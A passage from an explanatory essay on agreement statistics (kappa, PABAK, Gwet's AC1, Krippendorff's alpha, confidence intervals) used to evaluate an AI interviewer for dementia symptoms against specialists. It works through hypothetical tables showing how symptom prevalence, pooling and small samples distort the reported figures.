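Suppose a clinic considers a missed symptom five times as harmful as a false alarm. If the specialist is always right, the agent's 25 misses and nine false alarms give a harm score of 134 (25 × 5 + 9). An agent with nine misses and 25 false alarms would have the same kappa but a score of 70, about half as much. The factor of five is hypothetical, and a clinic would need different factors for different symptoms, because missing irritability is less serious than missing repeated falls. False alarms can also do harm if nobody checks them. A false report of visual hallucinations could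 lead a doctor to suspect dementia with Lewy bodies.

Ten missed reports of mild anxiety and ten missed reports of delusions have the same effect on a pooled kappa, so researchers should list which symptoms the agent missed and which only the agent reported.

### "Substantial" agreement and other labels

Papers often translate kappa into words, usually with the scale from Landis and Koch. It labels agreement "poor" below 0, "slight" up to 0.20, "fair" up to 0.40, "moderate" up to 0.60, "substantial" up to 0.80 and "almost perfect" above that. Breithaupt and colleagues use this scale to call the annotators' kappa of 0.72 to 0.73 "substantial". Landis and Koch described the divisions as "clearly arbitrary" and offered them as benchmarks for discussing their multiple sclerosis example. They gave no evidence that a kappa of 0.61, where "substantial" begins, was good enough for any clinical purpose.

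McHugh, who mistakenly attributes the scale to Cohen, considers it too lenient for health research and proposes a stricter one. On McHugh's scale, a kappa of 0.40 to 0.59 is "weak", 0.60 to 0.79 is "moderate" and 0.80 to 0.90 is "strong", and anything below 0.60 is inadequate. *Inter-examiner reliability study of physical examination procedures to assess the cervical spine* cites a more lenient proposal, that any kappa above 0.40 is acceptable for tests used in the clinic.

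| Emory comparison | Kappa | Landis and Koch | McHugh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent and specialist | 0.70 | Substantial | Moderate |
| Agent and consensus | 0.80 | Substantial | Strong |

On McHugh's scale, re-reading the transcripts raises the agent's agreement from "moderate" to "strong". On the older scale, the incorrect value of 0.82 would count as "almost perfect". The pooled kappa of 0.64 for the two invented interviewers, who agreed only that delusions are rarer than memory problems, would count as "substantial".

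McHugh's concern about lenient standards is reasonable, but the argument for the new cut-offs is weak. McHugh argues that 61% agreement would leave almost 40% of the data faulty, but a kappa of 0.61 corresponds to raw agreement of about 80% when expected agreement is 50%, as at Emory. McHugh also squares kappa, as one would a correlation coefficient, to estimate the percentage of data that are reliable, so a kappa of 0.70 would mean that 49% are. Vanbelle and colleagues explain that kappa already approximates the share of variation in the labels that comes from real differences between patients, so 0.70 would mean roughly 70%, without squaring. They caution that even this reading treats a yes/no label as if it were a continuous measurement.

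Vanbelle and colleagues advise against verbal scales altogether. The agreement a study needs depends on its purpose, and a label does not reflect the uncertainty in the estimate. Researchers also apply the labels to coefficients other than those they were designed for. For an AI interviewer, a more useful standard would be a limit that clinicians set before the study, such as no more than one missed core symptom per five patients.

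### Choosing the statistic to fit the question

Raw agreement is the right statistic if a clinic wants to know how many entries in the history would differ if one interviewer replaced another, ideally with positive and negative agreement reported beside it. *Assessing agreement using Cohen’s kappa*, a textbook section, goes too far in concluding that the proportion of agreement "tells us nothing at all". In its example, two observers agree on 68% of subjects although their ratings are unrelated. That agreement is not evidence that either observer can tell the subjects apart, but it does mean that replacing one observer with the other would change about a third of the findings.

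Kappa is more suitable than raw agreement for measuring whether the interviews distinguish between patients. In a memory clinic, where most patients have memory problems, an agent that reported them in everyone would have high raw agreement with specialists, but its kappa for that symptom would be 0. Kappa also depends on how common the symptom is, so kappas are safest to compare when they come from the same patients.

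Sensitivity and specificity are appropriate when researchers have good reason to treat one source as correct. They distinguish missed symptoms from invented ones, which makes them more useful than kappa for deciding whether an agent is safe to use. If neither source can be treated as correct, the same percentages are still useful as per cent agreement. A doctor deciding whether to trust an "absent" in the transcript needs the percentage of the agent's "absent" findings that the specialist agreed with, which was 78% at Emory.

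Researchers should choose their main statistic before they see the data, because the same results can look modest or excellent depending on which statistic they report. The Emory study was exploratory and had no prespecified primary endpoint, which is normal for a pilot. For the same 229 pairs, its first table alone gives a kappa of 0.70, a sensitivity of 81%, raw agreement of 85%, and a positive per cent agreement of 92% when the agent's findings are the reference.

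## How rare and common symptoms distort agreement

Kappa for a single symptom can be low when almost every patient has that symptom or almost none does, even if both interviewers are accurate. Pooling different symptoms can produce a high kappa even if the interviewers agree on little except which symptoms are common. Both problems are likely in a memory clinic because symptoms there differ widely in prevalence.

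### Same accuracy, different kappas

In a hypothetical example, an agent and a specialist interview the same 2,000 patients, of whom 100 (5%) have delusions. Measured against the truth, each has a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 95%, and their errors are independent. On average, they both find the delusions in 72.25 of the 100 patients who have them (85% of 85%) and both wrongly report delusions in 4.75 of the other 1,900 (5% of 5%). The remaining cells of the two-by-two table are calculated in the same way.

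| | Patients with delusions | Patients without | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Both report delusions** | 72.25 | 4.75 | 77 |
| **Only the agent does** | 12.75 | 90.25 | 103 |
| **Only the specialist does** | 12.75 | 90.25 | 103 |
| **Neither does** | 2.25 | 1,714.75 | 1,717 |
| **Total** | 100 | 1,900 | 2,000 |

The interviews match on 77 + 1,717 = 1,794 patients, so raw agreement is 0.897. Each interviewer reports delusions in 180 patients, or 9%. Independent labels with those totals would match in 0.09² + 0.91² = 0.836 of patients. Kappa is therefore:

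(0.897 − 0.836) / (1 − 0.836) = 0.37

The same two interviewers get very different kappas for symptoms that are more common.

| Prevalence | Raw agreement | Expected agreement | Kappa | "Present" labels that are right | "Absent" labels that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 82.5% | 50.5% | 0.65 | 94% | 86% |
| 5% | 89.7% | 83.6% | 0.37 | 47% | 99% |
| 95% | 75.3% | 69.2% | 0.20 | 99.7% | 25% |

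The last two columns show that the low kappas partly reflect real diagnostic errors. When 5% of patients have delusions, more than half of each interviewer's positive reports (95 of 180) are false alarms. When 95% of patients have the symptom, three out of four "absent" labels are wrong. Kappa is lower at 95% than at 5% because these interviewers are more likely to miss a symptom that is present than to report one that is absent, and a very common symptom gives them many more chances to miss it.

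If two interviewers are equally accurate and make independent errors, kappa simplifies to:

kappa = (sensitivity + specificity − 1)² × *P*(1 − *P*) / (*Q*(1 − *Q*))

Here *P* is the prevalence and *Q* is the share of patients that each interviewer labels "present". *P*(1 − *P*) measures how much patients really differ, and it shrinks towards zero as they become more alike. *Q*(1 − *Q*) measures how much the labels differ, errors included. For delusions, the calculation is 0.64 × 0.0475 / 0.0819 = 0.37, where 0.64 comes from the interviewers' accuracy and is the same at every prevalence.

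### Two paradoxes and two indices

In 1990, Alvan Feinstein and Domenic Cicchetti described two paradoxes of kappa. First, kappa can be low despite high raw agreement when one label is much more common than the other, as with the delusions. Second, kappa can be higher when the two interviewers differ in how often they find a symptom than when they find it equally often.

A difference in how often two interviewers report a symptom can raise kappa even when raw agreement stays the same. In a hypothetical sample of 100 patients, both interviews find a symptom in five patients and neither finds it in 65, so they disagree on 30. If the disagreements split evenly, each interviewer finds the symptom in 20 patients and kappa is 0.06. If the agent alone reports the symptom in all 30, it finds the symptom in 35 patients, seven times as many as the specialist's five. Kappa then rises to 0.18, although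 raw agreement is still 70%.

Byrt, Bishop and Carlin separated these effects in 1993 with the two indices that appear in the online notes *Reliability/cate/Kappa Variations*. The prevalence index (PI) is the share of pairs in which both interviews found the symptom minus the share in which neither did. The bias index (BI) is the difference between the shares that the two interviewers labelled "present". They also proposed a prevalence-adjusted, bias-adjusted kappa, or PABAK, which for yes/no labels is twice the raw agreement minus 1. Ordinary kappa is related to it by:

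kappa = (PABAK − PI² + BI²) / (1 − PI² + BI²)

A large prevalence index lowers kappa, and a large bias index raises it. In the example with 30 disagreements, PABAK is 0.40 and the prevalence index is −0.60. If only the agent records the symptom in all 30 disagreements, the bias index changes from 0 to 0.30, which accounts for the whole rise in kappa.

For the first Emory table, the prevalence index is 0.07 and the bias index, agent minus specialist, is −0.07. Their squares almost cancel in the formula relating kappa to PABAK, so both statistics are 0.70. The prevalence index is small because the table mixes symptoms that most patients had with symptoms that few had. Either paradox could therefore affect the kappa for any one symptom, even though neither seems to affect the overall Emory kappa in these reconstructed figures.

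### The earlier argument over rare psychiatric disorders

Psychiatric researchers had already argued about kappa in the 1980s, when surveys of the general public compared diagnoses by lay interviewers with those by psychiatrists and most of the disorders were rare. Langenbucher, Labouvie and Morgenstern (1996), in *Measuring Diagnostic Agreement*, recount the dispute. In 1981, Grove and colleagues had advised against using kappa at all if 5% of a sample or fewer had the disorder. In 1985, Spitznagel and Helzer recommended a different coefficient for very rare or very common disorders, Yule's Y. If *a* is the number of patients in whom both interviewers find the disorder, *d* the number in whom neither does, and *b* and *c* the two kinds of mismatch, then:

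Y = (√(*ad*) − √(*bc*)) / (√(*ad*) + √(*bc*))

For the two equally accurate interviewers above, Y is 0.65 at 50% prevalence, 0.56 at 5% and 0.27 at 95%, so it also falls when a symptom is very rare or very common, though less than kappa does. Shrout, Spitzer and Fleiss made this objection in 1987 and added that Y tends to be large when most mismatches go in the same direction. If they all do, *bc* is zero and Y is exactly 1. The agent that reported a symptom in 35 patients when the specialist found it in five would have a perfect score, as would the Emory agent against the consensus reference, with 23 misses and no false alarms.

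Helena Kraemer, another critic of the proposal, had treated kappa as a reliability coefficient, meaning the share of variation in the labels that reflects real differences between patients. On that view, kappa should depend on prevalence, because when patients are nearly all alike, they are harder to tell apart and the same error rate accounts for more of the variation in the labels. *A Reappraisal of the Kappa Coefficient* also describes kappa's strong dependence on prevalence, but identifies a use for kappa. Under certain conditions, it indicates how much random labelling errors will weaken an association, such as one between a symptom and a disease.

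Kraemer's argument is convincing as long as readers don't treat kappa as a fixed property of the interviewer. A lower kappa for delusions (0.37) than for disturbed sleep (0.65) does not show that the AI interviewer asks about delusions badly.

Both sides in the 1980s assumed that sensitivity and specificity stay the same when prevalence changes. Langenbucher and colleagues tested that assumption with 370 people from substance use clinics, applying the diagnostic rules of two editions of the psychiatric manual DSM to the same interviews. For opiate dependence, kappa between the two sets of rules fell from 0.90 among all participants to 0.84 among those who had used opiates at least six times and 0.73 among those with at least one symptom of dependence. The share diagnosed under the newer rules rose from 16% to 46% to 66% across these groups.

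The specificity of the older rules, measured against the newer ones, fell from 97% to 88% to 73% across the three groups. People who had never used opiates were easy to classify, and each restriction removed more of the easy cases. If accuracy had stayed fixed, kappa should have risen between the first two groups, because a prevalence of 46% is nearly ideal for it. Yule's Y also fell, from 0.94 to 0.79, and Langenbucher and colleagues concluded that kappa should remain the default.

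Adding healthy volunteers to a study of an AI interviewer could also make agreement look better without any change in the agent, because most dementia symptoms are easy to label "absent" in healthy people. All the Emory patients had suspected dementia, so that study is a harder test in this respect.

### 97% agreement and a kappa of −0.01

Recent studies of language models contain examples of the first paradox. In *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence*, Tan, Dai and colleagues (2026) used AI to generate conversations between doctors and patients, then asked clinicians to check them. Two groups of clinicians scored whether each conversation properly included a particular guideline recommendation, using 0, 0.5 or 1. Their scores were identical 97.05% of the time, but kappa was −0.01. When they judged whether a shortened conversation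 was a suitable lead-in to the recommendation, they agreed 86.6% of the time and kappa was 0.29.

Tan and colleagues attribute the low kappas to extreme imbalance, since more than 90% of conversations received full marks on both questions. They are right, but the kappa of −0.01 also implies that the agreement expected by chance was about 97.1%, slightly more than the clinicians achieved. The two groups can therefore hardly ever have given the same low score to the same conversation. Their ratings are good evidence that nearly all the conversations were suitable, but they provide no evidence that clinicians can reliably identify the unsuitable ones.

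The Emory study has a similar result, though for the agent's behaviour rather than for symptoms. Breithaupt and colleagues used a newer model, Claude 4 Sonnet, to label everything the agent said, and compared its labels with those of the two annotators who checked topic coverage in five interviews. One label recorded whether the agent had misunderstood the patient or informant. The model and one of the annotators agreed on this label for 94.9% of the agent's utterances, but Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.49.

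Krippendorff's alpha works with disagreement instead of agreement:

alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / expected disagreement

Expected disagreement is the probability that two labels drawn at random from the pool of all annotators' labels differ. Alpha can handle several annotators, missing labels and ordered categories. With two annotators and yes/no labels, it is usually very close to kappa.

Observed disagreement on misunderstandings was 5.1%, so an alpha of 0.49 implies an expected disagreement of about 10%. The formula gives that figure if about 5% of the labels were "misunderstanding", and only about half of those labels would then have had a match from the other source. Breithaupt and colleagues note that alpha tends to be conservative when a label is rare. Here, though, it reflects agreement on misunderstandings fairly well, while the 94.9% raw agreement comes mostly from utterances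 where nothing went wrong.

The other annotator agreed with the model slightly less often, 94.1% of the time, but alpha was higher, at 0.65. This can happen only if the label was more common in this comparison. A reconstruction indicates that it was nearly twice as common, which suggests that the two comparisons did not cover exactly the same utterances.

*Do not force agreement* (2016), written in a dispute with Klaus Krippendorff, who originated alpha, objects to describing alpha's correction as one for "chance" agreement. It cites two studies in which alpha's estimate of chance agreement was higher for easier labelling tasks, where people should have less need to guess. It argues that this is because the estimate mainly reflects how unevenly the labels are distributed.

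Nobody labelled any of the Emory agent's utterances antisocial or impolite. Raw agreement was 100%, but alpha was undefined because observed and expected disagreement were both zero, and kappa would be undefined too. The same will happen with any symptom that neither interview finds in any patient. Researchers should report such a symptom as a count, for example "found by neither interviewer in 25 patients". Leaving it out would hide that the AI interviewer covered it, and calling it perfect agreement would suggest that the AI interviewer can detect a symptom it may never have encountered.

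### PABAK and Gwet's AC1

PABAK avoids undefined values and low scores for rare symptoms only because it is raw agreement on a different scale. An agreement of 90% always becomes 0.80, whether the interviewers found the symptom in the same patients or in entirely different ones. Gwet (2008) shows in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement* that PABAK stays constant as prevalence changes if sensitivity equals specificity. Otherwise it also varies with prevalence, from 0.51 to 0.79 for the two interviewers at the start of this section.

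Gwet proposed a different correction for chance, the coefficient AC1. It has the same form as kappa, but its expected agreement comes from a model of guessing:

1. A rater either knows the right label or guesses by tossing a fair coin.
2. Agreement is due to chance only if at least one rater guessed, and half of such cases will match.
3. Nobody can observe how often raters guess, so Gwet estimates it from the labels. If *q* is the average share of "present" labels, the estimate is 4*q*(1 − *q*), which is 100% when the labels split evenly and close to zero when nearly all are the same.
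4. Expected agreement is half of that, or 2*q*(1 − *q*).

For delusions in the first example, *q* is 0.09, so expected agreement is 0.164 for AC1, compared with 0.836 for kappa. AC1 is then (0.897 − 0.164) / (1 − 0.164) = 0.88.

The first three rows of the next table show results for the two accurate interviewers. In the fourth row, each interviewer picks 5% of patients at random and reports the symptom in them. In the last row, the specialist finds the symptom in 5% of patients and the agent never finds it.

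| Interviewers | Raw agreement | Kappa | PABAK | AC1 | Positive agreement | Negative agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate, 50% prevalence | 82.5% | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 81% | 84% |
| Accurate, 5% prevalence | 89.7% | 0.37 | 0.79 | 0.88 | 43% | 94% |
| Accurate, 95% prevalence | 75.3% | 0.20 | 0.51 | 0.64 | 85% | 35% |
| Both pick 5% at random | 90.5% | 0 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 5% | 95% |
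| Agent never finds it | 95.0% | 0 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0% | 97% |

At 5% prevalence, AC1 is higher for the random interviewers than for the accurate ones, and highest for the agent that misses every case. PABAK gives the same ranking. Kappa is low for the accurate interviewers but still distinguishes them from the other two pairs.

Gwet's case for AC1 starts with an example in which two raters agree that 118 of 125 people have a trait and disagree about the other seven. Raw agreement is 94.4%, but kappa is −0.02. Gwet considers this absurd and expects such raters to be highly reliable; AC1 is 0.94. *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet's Chance Agreement Model* states the underlying objection that two experts may label most cases "present" because they correctly see that most are, yet they get no credit for that expertise under kappa.

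Gwet also ran simulations in which 95% of people had the trait and each rater guessed 5% of the time and was right the rest of the time. Kappa was 32% to 39% below the true reliability, while AC1 was within 1% of it. These raters classify 97.5% of people correctly, so a kappa of roughly 0.64 seems too low.

Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, reply that the simulations prove little, because Gwet defined the "true" reliability by the same guessing model that produced AC1. They also note that 2*q*(1 − *q*) is the probability that two independent raters who report the symptom equally often would disagree. AC1 therefore compares observed agreement with expected disagreement. As a symptom becomes rarer, independent raters become more likely to agree by chance, but AC1's correction for chance gets smaller.

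In their most telling example, two raters each label 90% of cases "present". The raters' agreement is lowest, at 80%, when they never label the same case "absent". Even then, AC1 is 0.76, while kappa is −0.11. In Gwet's own similar example of 125 people, one rater found the trait absent in two people and the other in five, with nobody in common. The raters agreed about most people, but this doesn't show that either could recognise someone without the trait.

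The dispute is about whether uneven labels are a sign of knowledge. Gwet's model assumes they are, because a rater who tossed a coin would produce an even split. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* notes that AC1's expected agreement can never exceed 0.5, even if some raters label at random. In a dementia interview, an agent or annotator with too little information usually defaults to "absent" rather than choosing at random, as GPT-4o did when it filled in forms on topics that nobody had raised. These defaults make the labels more uneven, which AC1 treats as a sign of certainty.

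AC1 became more popular after Wongpakaran, Wongpakaran and colleagues, including Gwet, used it in *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1* (2013) to measure agreement between two separate interviews about personality disorders with each of 67 patients. They described their AC1 values with Landis and Koch's verbal scale, as many others have since. Vach and Gerke object that the scale was meant for kappa, which is usually lower than AC1 and often much lower. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* agrees that the scale is inappropriate for AC1 and that the two coefficients cannot be compared. On this scale, the accurate interviewers' agreement on delusions would be "fair" by kappa and "almost perfect" by AC1.

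Vach and Gerke leave open whether AC1 could have a separate role, with its own scale. For an AI interviewer, AC1 seems to add little to raw agreement and positive agreement. The choice of coefficient hardly matters when about half of patients have a symptom, as the balanced case in *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* confirms. For the first Emory table, kappa, PABAK, alpha and AC1 are all 0.70.

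No coefficient can make up for having too few patients with the symptom. Erdmann, De Mast and Warrens warn in *Some common errors of experimental design, interpretation and inference in agreement studies* that kappa becomes very imprecise when prevalence is far from 50%, especially in small samples. Recruiting more patients known to have delusions would raise the prevalence, but they also warn that non-random sampling can bias estimates of agreement. A study that recruits this way should report the agent's results in those patients separately, and should not present the resulting kappa as the value to expect in a typical clinic.

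### How pooling inflates kappa

Pooling symptoms has the opposite effect on kappa. The two invented interviewers who agreed only that memory problems are common and delusions are rare had a kappa of 0 for each symptom and 0.64 for both together. Pooling lowers expected agreement by an amount that depends on how much the symptoms differ in prevalence. If both interviewers find each symptom equally often, the expected agreement within symptoms is:

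pooled expected agreement + 2 × variance of prevalence across symptoms

With prevalences of 90% and 10%, the standard deviation is 40 percentage points and the variance is 0.16. The expected agreement within symptoms is therefore 0.50 + 0.32 = 0.82, which equals the two interviewers' raw agreement.

An agent could score even higher without interviewing any patients. Suppose it reports memory problems in every patient and delusions in none, while the specialist finds memory problems in 90% and delusions in 10%. For the two symptoms together, the agent's raw agreement, sensitivity and specificity are all 90%, and its pooled kappa is 0.80. Its kappa matches the Emory agent's against the consensus reference, and its sensitivity is higher than the Emory agent's in any account of the study.

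The pooled statistics do not rule out that the agent worked like this, although the Emory transcripts make it implausible, since patients gave the agent detailed examples from their own lives. How inflated the statistics are depends on how much prevalence varied across symptoms, which Breithaupt and colleagues do not report. The next table takes the raw agreement of 0.85 and pooled kappa of 0.70 from the first Emory table and shows what kappa within symptoms would be for different amounts of variation in prevalence. The values are reconstructions that assume both interviewers found each symptom equally often.

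| Standard deviation of prevalence | Example | Kappa within symptoms |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | Every symptom has the same prevalence | 0.70 |
| 20 points | Half at 70%, half at 30% | 0.65 |
| 30 points | Half at 80%, half at 20% | 0.54 |
| 40 points | Half at 90%, half at 10% | 0.17 |

A standard deviation of 20 to 30 points is plausible for a list that runs from memory problems to hallucinations. Kappa within symptoms would then be 0.54 to 0.65, which is lower than 0.70 but still clearly better than chance. Breithaupt and colleagues could replace this guess with the real figure from their existing labels. They could also calculate how well a fixed list of answers would have matched the specialists, with each symptom marked "present" or "absent" according to which was more common. The agent's margin over that list would be better evidence of elicitation than the pooled sensitivity alone.

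Pooling also lets common symptoms outweigh rare ones. If an agent finds 95 of 100 reports of common symptoms but only two of ten reports of delusions, its pooled sensitivity is 88%. Breithaupt and colleagues say they looked at individual symptoms to avoid masking poor performance in this way, though most of those estimates were very imprecise.

### Keeping symptoms apart

The most informative remedy would be to publish a two-by-two table for every symptom. The first Emory comparison had 229 pairs across 35 symptoms, so each table would contain an average of six or seven pairs, too few for a useful kappa. Readers could still use the counts to see which symptoms the agent missed, combine the results with those of later studies and calculate other statistics.

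To get a single figure that pooling does not inflate, researchers can either average the kappas of the individual symptoms, or average raw agreement and expected agreement separately across symptoms and calculate one kappa from the two averages. These methods can give different answers. The next table shows three invented symptoms in the same 100 patients.

| Symptom | Both find it | Only the agent | Only the specialist | Neither | Raw agreement | Expected agreement | Kappa |
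|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory problems | 85 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.44 |
| Disturbed sleep | 40 | 10 | 10 | 40 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Delusions | 2 | 3 | 3 | 92 | 0.94 | 0.905 | 0.37 |
| **Pooled** | 127 | 18 | 18 | 137 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.76 |

The pooled kappa of 0.76 is higher than the kappa for any of the three symptoms, and the simple average of those three kappas is 0.47. Taking a simple average is a basic form of stratified kappa, which combines kappas from different groups, or strata, and often gives more weight to those with more data. The simple average is easy to explain, but a symptom that only one or two patients have can produce an extreme kappa, and a symptom that nobody reports has no kappa to average.

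Averaging raw and expected agreement over the symptoms gives 0.880 and 0.742, and a kappa of (0.880 − 0.742) / (1 − 0.742) = 0.54. This method works better with sparse data, because a symptom that neither interviewer finds in anyone adds zero to the numerator and denominator instead of making the result undefined. *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* combines categories in a similar way, by adding up the agreement beyond chance and the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. It also recommends checking each category's kappa, because the total can hide a paradox in one category.

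That advice applies equally to symptoms. In the example, disturbed sleep accounts for 65% of the weight in the averaged kappa and delusions for 12%, because a symptom's weight depends on how much agreement beyond chance is possible. The averaged kappa of 0.54 would hardly change if the agent missed every patient with delusions.

One can also test whether agreement differs between symptoms before combining them. *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* gives such a test for AC1 and a method for estimating a shared value. But with six or seven pairs per symptom, a test would miss all but the largest differences. The same patients also appear under every symptom, so the groups are not independent.

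For a study the size of Emory's, the averaged kappa is the best single figure to report with the pooled sensitivity and specificity. Rare symptoms that would change a patient's diagnosis or care, such as hallucinations, delusions and repeated falls, each need a separate line. That line should give three counts: patients in whom both interviews found the symptom, patients in whom only the agent's did, and patients in whom only the specialist's did.

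## What small samples do to the estimates

Reporting each important symptom separately shows which ones the agent misses, but the counts become so small that one patient can change the result. In an invented study of 24 patients, both interviews find delusions in two patients, the agent alone finds them in one, the specialist alone in another, and neither in the other 20. Kappa is 0.62, which is "substantial" agreement on Landis and Koch's scale. If the agent had missed one of the two shared cases, kappa would be 0.33, which is "fair".

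Gwet's AC1 falls only from 0.89 to 0.85 because it mostly reflects the 20 patients in whom neither interview found delusions. It therefore shows little about how well the interviews agree when delusions are present. The number of patients in whom both interviews found delusions has halved, and positive agreement has dropped from 67% to 40%.

### Putting a range around kappa

A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that should capture the true value in about 95% of repeated studies. The usual interval for kappa is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, and the simplest standard error is:

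√(Po(1 − Po) / (*n*(1 − Pe)²))

For the 24 patients, Po is 0.917 and Pe is 0.781, so the standard error is 0.26 and the interval runs from 0.11 to 1.12. Kappa cannot exceed 1, so the approximation has failed. NCSS's *Confidence Intervals for Kappa*, a software manual, notes that Fleiss, Cohen and Everitt criticised the assumptions behind this formula in 1969 and published a more accurate one. Their version gives 0.14 to 1.10, which still exceeds 1. Both intervals extend equally far above and below the estimate, but because only four patients had any positive finding, the true kappa could be much further below the estimate than above it.

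*Beyond kappa* (Banerjee, Capozzoli and colleagues, 1999) reviews the alternatives to kappa and reports that the standard interval for a close relative of kappa works reasonably only in very large samples. For weighted kappa, it cites a minimum of 16*m*² subjects, where *m* is the number of labels. With only two labels, such as "present" and "absent", weighted kappa is the same as ordinary kappa, and the minimum is 64 patients.

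For smaller studies, they recommend a goodness-of-fit interval that Donner and Eliasziw proposed in 1992. It tries out possible values of kappa and keeps those that fit the data. If *q* is the average share of "present" labels, a given kappa predicts these numbers of patients:

- Both interviews find the symptom: *n*(*q*² + *q*(1 − *q*) × kappa)
- Only one finds it: 2*nq*(1 − *q*)(1 − kappa)
- Neither finds it: *n*((1 − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*) × kappa)

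A chi-square statistic measures how far the predictions are from the observed counts of 2, 2 and 20. If kappa were 0, the predictions would be about 0.4, 5.2 and 18.4, and the statistic would be 9.2. The interval, 0.13 to 0.89, includes every kappa for which the statistic is below 3.84.

Another option is the bootstrap, which imitates repeated studies by resampling. A computer draws 24 patients at random from the original 24, so that some appear more than once and others not at all, and calculates kappa. It repeats this thousands of times and reports the range containing the middle 95% of the results. In this example, about 12% of resamples would contain neither of the two shared cases, so kappa would be zero, negative or impossible to calculate. In another 11%, both mismatched patients would be missing and kappa would be 1.

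| Method | 95% interval for a kappa of 0.62 |
|---|---|
| Simple standard error | 0.11 to 1.12 |
| Fleiss, Cohen and Everitt's standard error | 0.14 to 1.10 |
| Goodness of fit | 0.13 to 0.89 |
| Bootstrap | −0.06 to 1.00 |

The goodness-of-fit interval is the most believable of the four, though a predicted count of 0.4 is very small for a chi-square statistic. The method also assumes that both interviewers find the symptom equally often. In *Evaluation of confidence intervals for the kappa statistic*, Parpia, Koval and Donner calculated how well it performs when the rates differ, and they recommend it if the difference is less than 10 percentage points. The rates differ by seven points in the first Emory table and by just over ten in the comparison with the consensus reference, so the method would be doubtful in that comparison even if the pairs were independent.

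AC1 has similar problems in small samples. *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* simulated 10,000 studies for each of many scenarios. With two groups of 20 subjects and a true AC1 of 0.7, the simplest 95% interval contained the true value in only 92.4% of simulated studies, compared with 96.3% for a more elaborate method.

Positive agreement is easier to handle because it can be calculated from a simple proportion. Let *p* be the number of patients in whom both interviews found the symptom, divided by the number in whom at least one did. Positive agreement is then 2*p*/(1 + *p*). *Kappa statistic to measure agreement beyond chance in free-response assessments* uses the same formula for studies that record only positive findings. It calculates a confidence interval for *p* and converts both ends. In the paper's simulations with 20 positive findings and a true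 value of 0.5, an exact interval contained the true value 96.9% of the time, and a slightly narrower approximate interval did so 94.4% of the time.

For delusions, *p* is two out of four, so positive agreement is 67%, with an exact interval of 13% to 97%. For the reconstructed 86% in the first Emory table, the same method with a Wilson interval for *p* gives an interval of 81% to 90%, if all pairs are treated as independent.

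### What five cases can show

The Emory results for individual symptoms have the same weakness, with a minimum of only five cases required per symptom. The January sensitivities for 18 symptoms ranged from 40% to 100%. In the first version, Breithaupt and colleagues reported sensitivities of 25% to 100% for 19 symptoms, with specificities of 50% to 100%. They acknowledge that the sample was too small for reliable estimates for each symptom.

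Five cases are too few to estimate sensitivity precisely, even when the agent finds all of them. The 95% Wilson interval is 57% to 100% for an agent that finds all five and 12% to 77% for one that finds only two, so the intervals overlap by 20 points despite the large difference in results.

Chance would also produce a wide spread between symptoms. Suppose the agent's true sensitivity is 83.5% for every symptom, and each of 18 symptoms has exactly five cases. There is a 47% chance that at least one symptom will have an observed sensitivity of 40% or lower. That chance would be lower with more cases per symptom, but the lowest figure in such a list is weak evidence that the agent asks badly about that symptom. Reading the transcripts of the missed cases would be more informative than comparing the percentages.

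Researchers need about 62 patients with a symptom to estimate a sensitivity of about 80% to within 10 percentage points. Emory's 139 "present" pairs (a reconstructed count) average about four per symptom.

Multilevel models are a compromise between pooling all symptoms and estimating each one separately. They estimate an overall sensitivity and how much symptoms and patients vary around it, and they pull each symptom's result towards the average. The pull is stronger for symptoms with fewer cases. For example, if the model gives the average of 83.5% as much weight as ten cases, a symptom detected in two of five cases gets an estimate of (2 + 8.35) / 15 = 69%.

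The data should determine that weight, but 25 patients provide little information about how much symptoms really differ. A Bayesian version adds a prior, which describes the values considered plausible before the study, and with so few patients the estimates may depend largely on the prior. The pull towards the average can also hide a real weakness. If the agent is good at finding memory problems but bad at finding delusions, the model will make it look better at finding delusions than it is. Researchers who use such a model should report the raw counts beside its estimates and show how the results change under a different prior.

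### Many pairs from few patients

Pooling symptoms gives much narrower intervals, but they are too narrow if calculated as though every symptom pair were independent. The first Emory table has 229 pairs from only 24 people, and several mismatches from one reticent patient provide less information than the same number from different patients.

Banerjee and colleagues discuss the same problem in eye research, where two doctors examine both eyes of each patient. They warn that treating a patient's eyes as independent observations can produce "unrealistically narrow confidence intervals". They describe a method by Oden that combines the kappas for left and right eyes and allows for the correlation between them. It assumes that both eyes have the same true kappa, which is reasonable for eyes but not for memory problems and delusions. Another method, by Schouten, averages observed and expected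 agreement over the two eyes before calculating kappa, much like the averaged kappa for several symptoms.

The design effect gives a rough idea of how much information clustering removes:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ

Here *m* is the average number of pairs per patient, and ρ (rho) measures how much more alike two pairs from one patient are than pairs from different patients. Every pair counts fully if ρ is 0, and all the pairs from one patient count as one if it is 1. At Emory, *m* is 229 / 24 = 9.5. With a ρ of 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 8.5 × 0.1 = 1.85, so the 229 pairs carry about as much information as 124 independent ones. The interval around kappa widens by a factor of 1.36, the square root of 1.85.

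The intervals in the next table are reconstructions, and the values of ρ are assumptions, because Breithaupt and colleagues did not report how the mismatches were distributed among patients.

| Assumed ρ | Design effect | Equivalent independent pairs | 95% interval for the Emory kappa of 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 229 | 0.61 to 0.80 |
| 0.05 | 1.43 | 160 | 0.59 to 0.81 |
| 0.1 | 1.85 | 124 | 0.58 to 0.83 |
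| 0.3 | 3.56 | 64 | 0.53 to 0.88 |

The published Wilson intervals also treat the pairs as independent. If ρ were 0.1, the interval around the January sensitivity of 83.5% would widen from 76.3% to 88.7% to about 75% to 90%. The change is modest because each patient contributed only five or six "present" pairs. The formula somewhat understates the effect when some patients contribute many more pairs than others, as they would if some interviews ended early.

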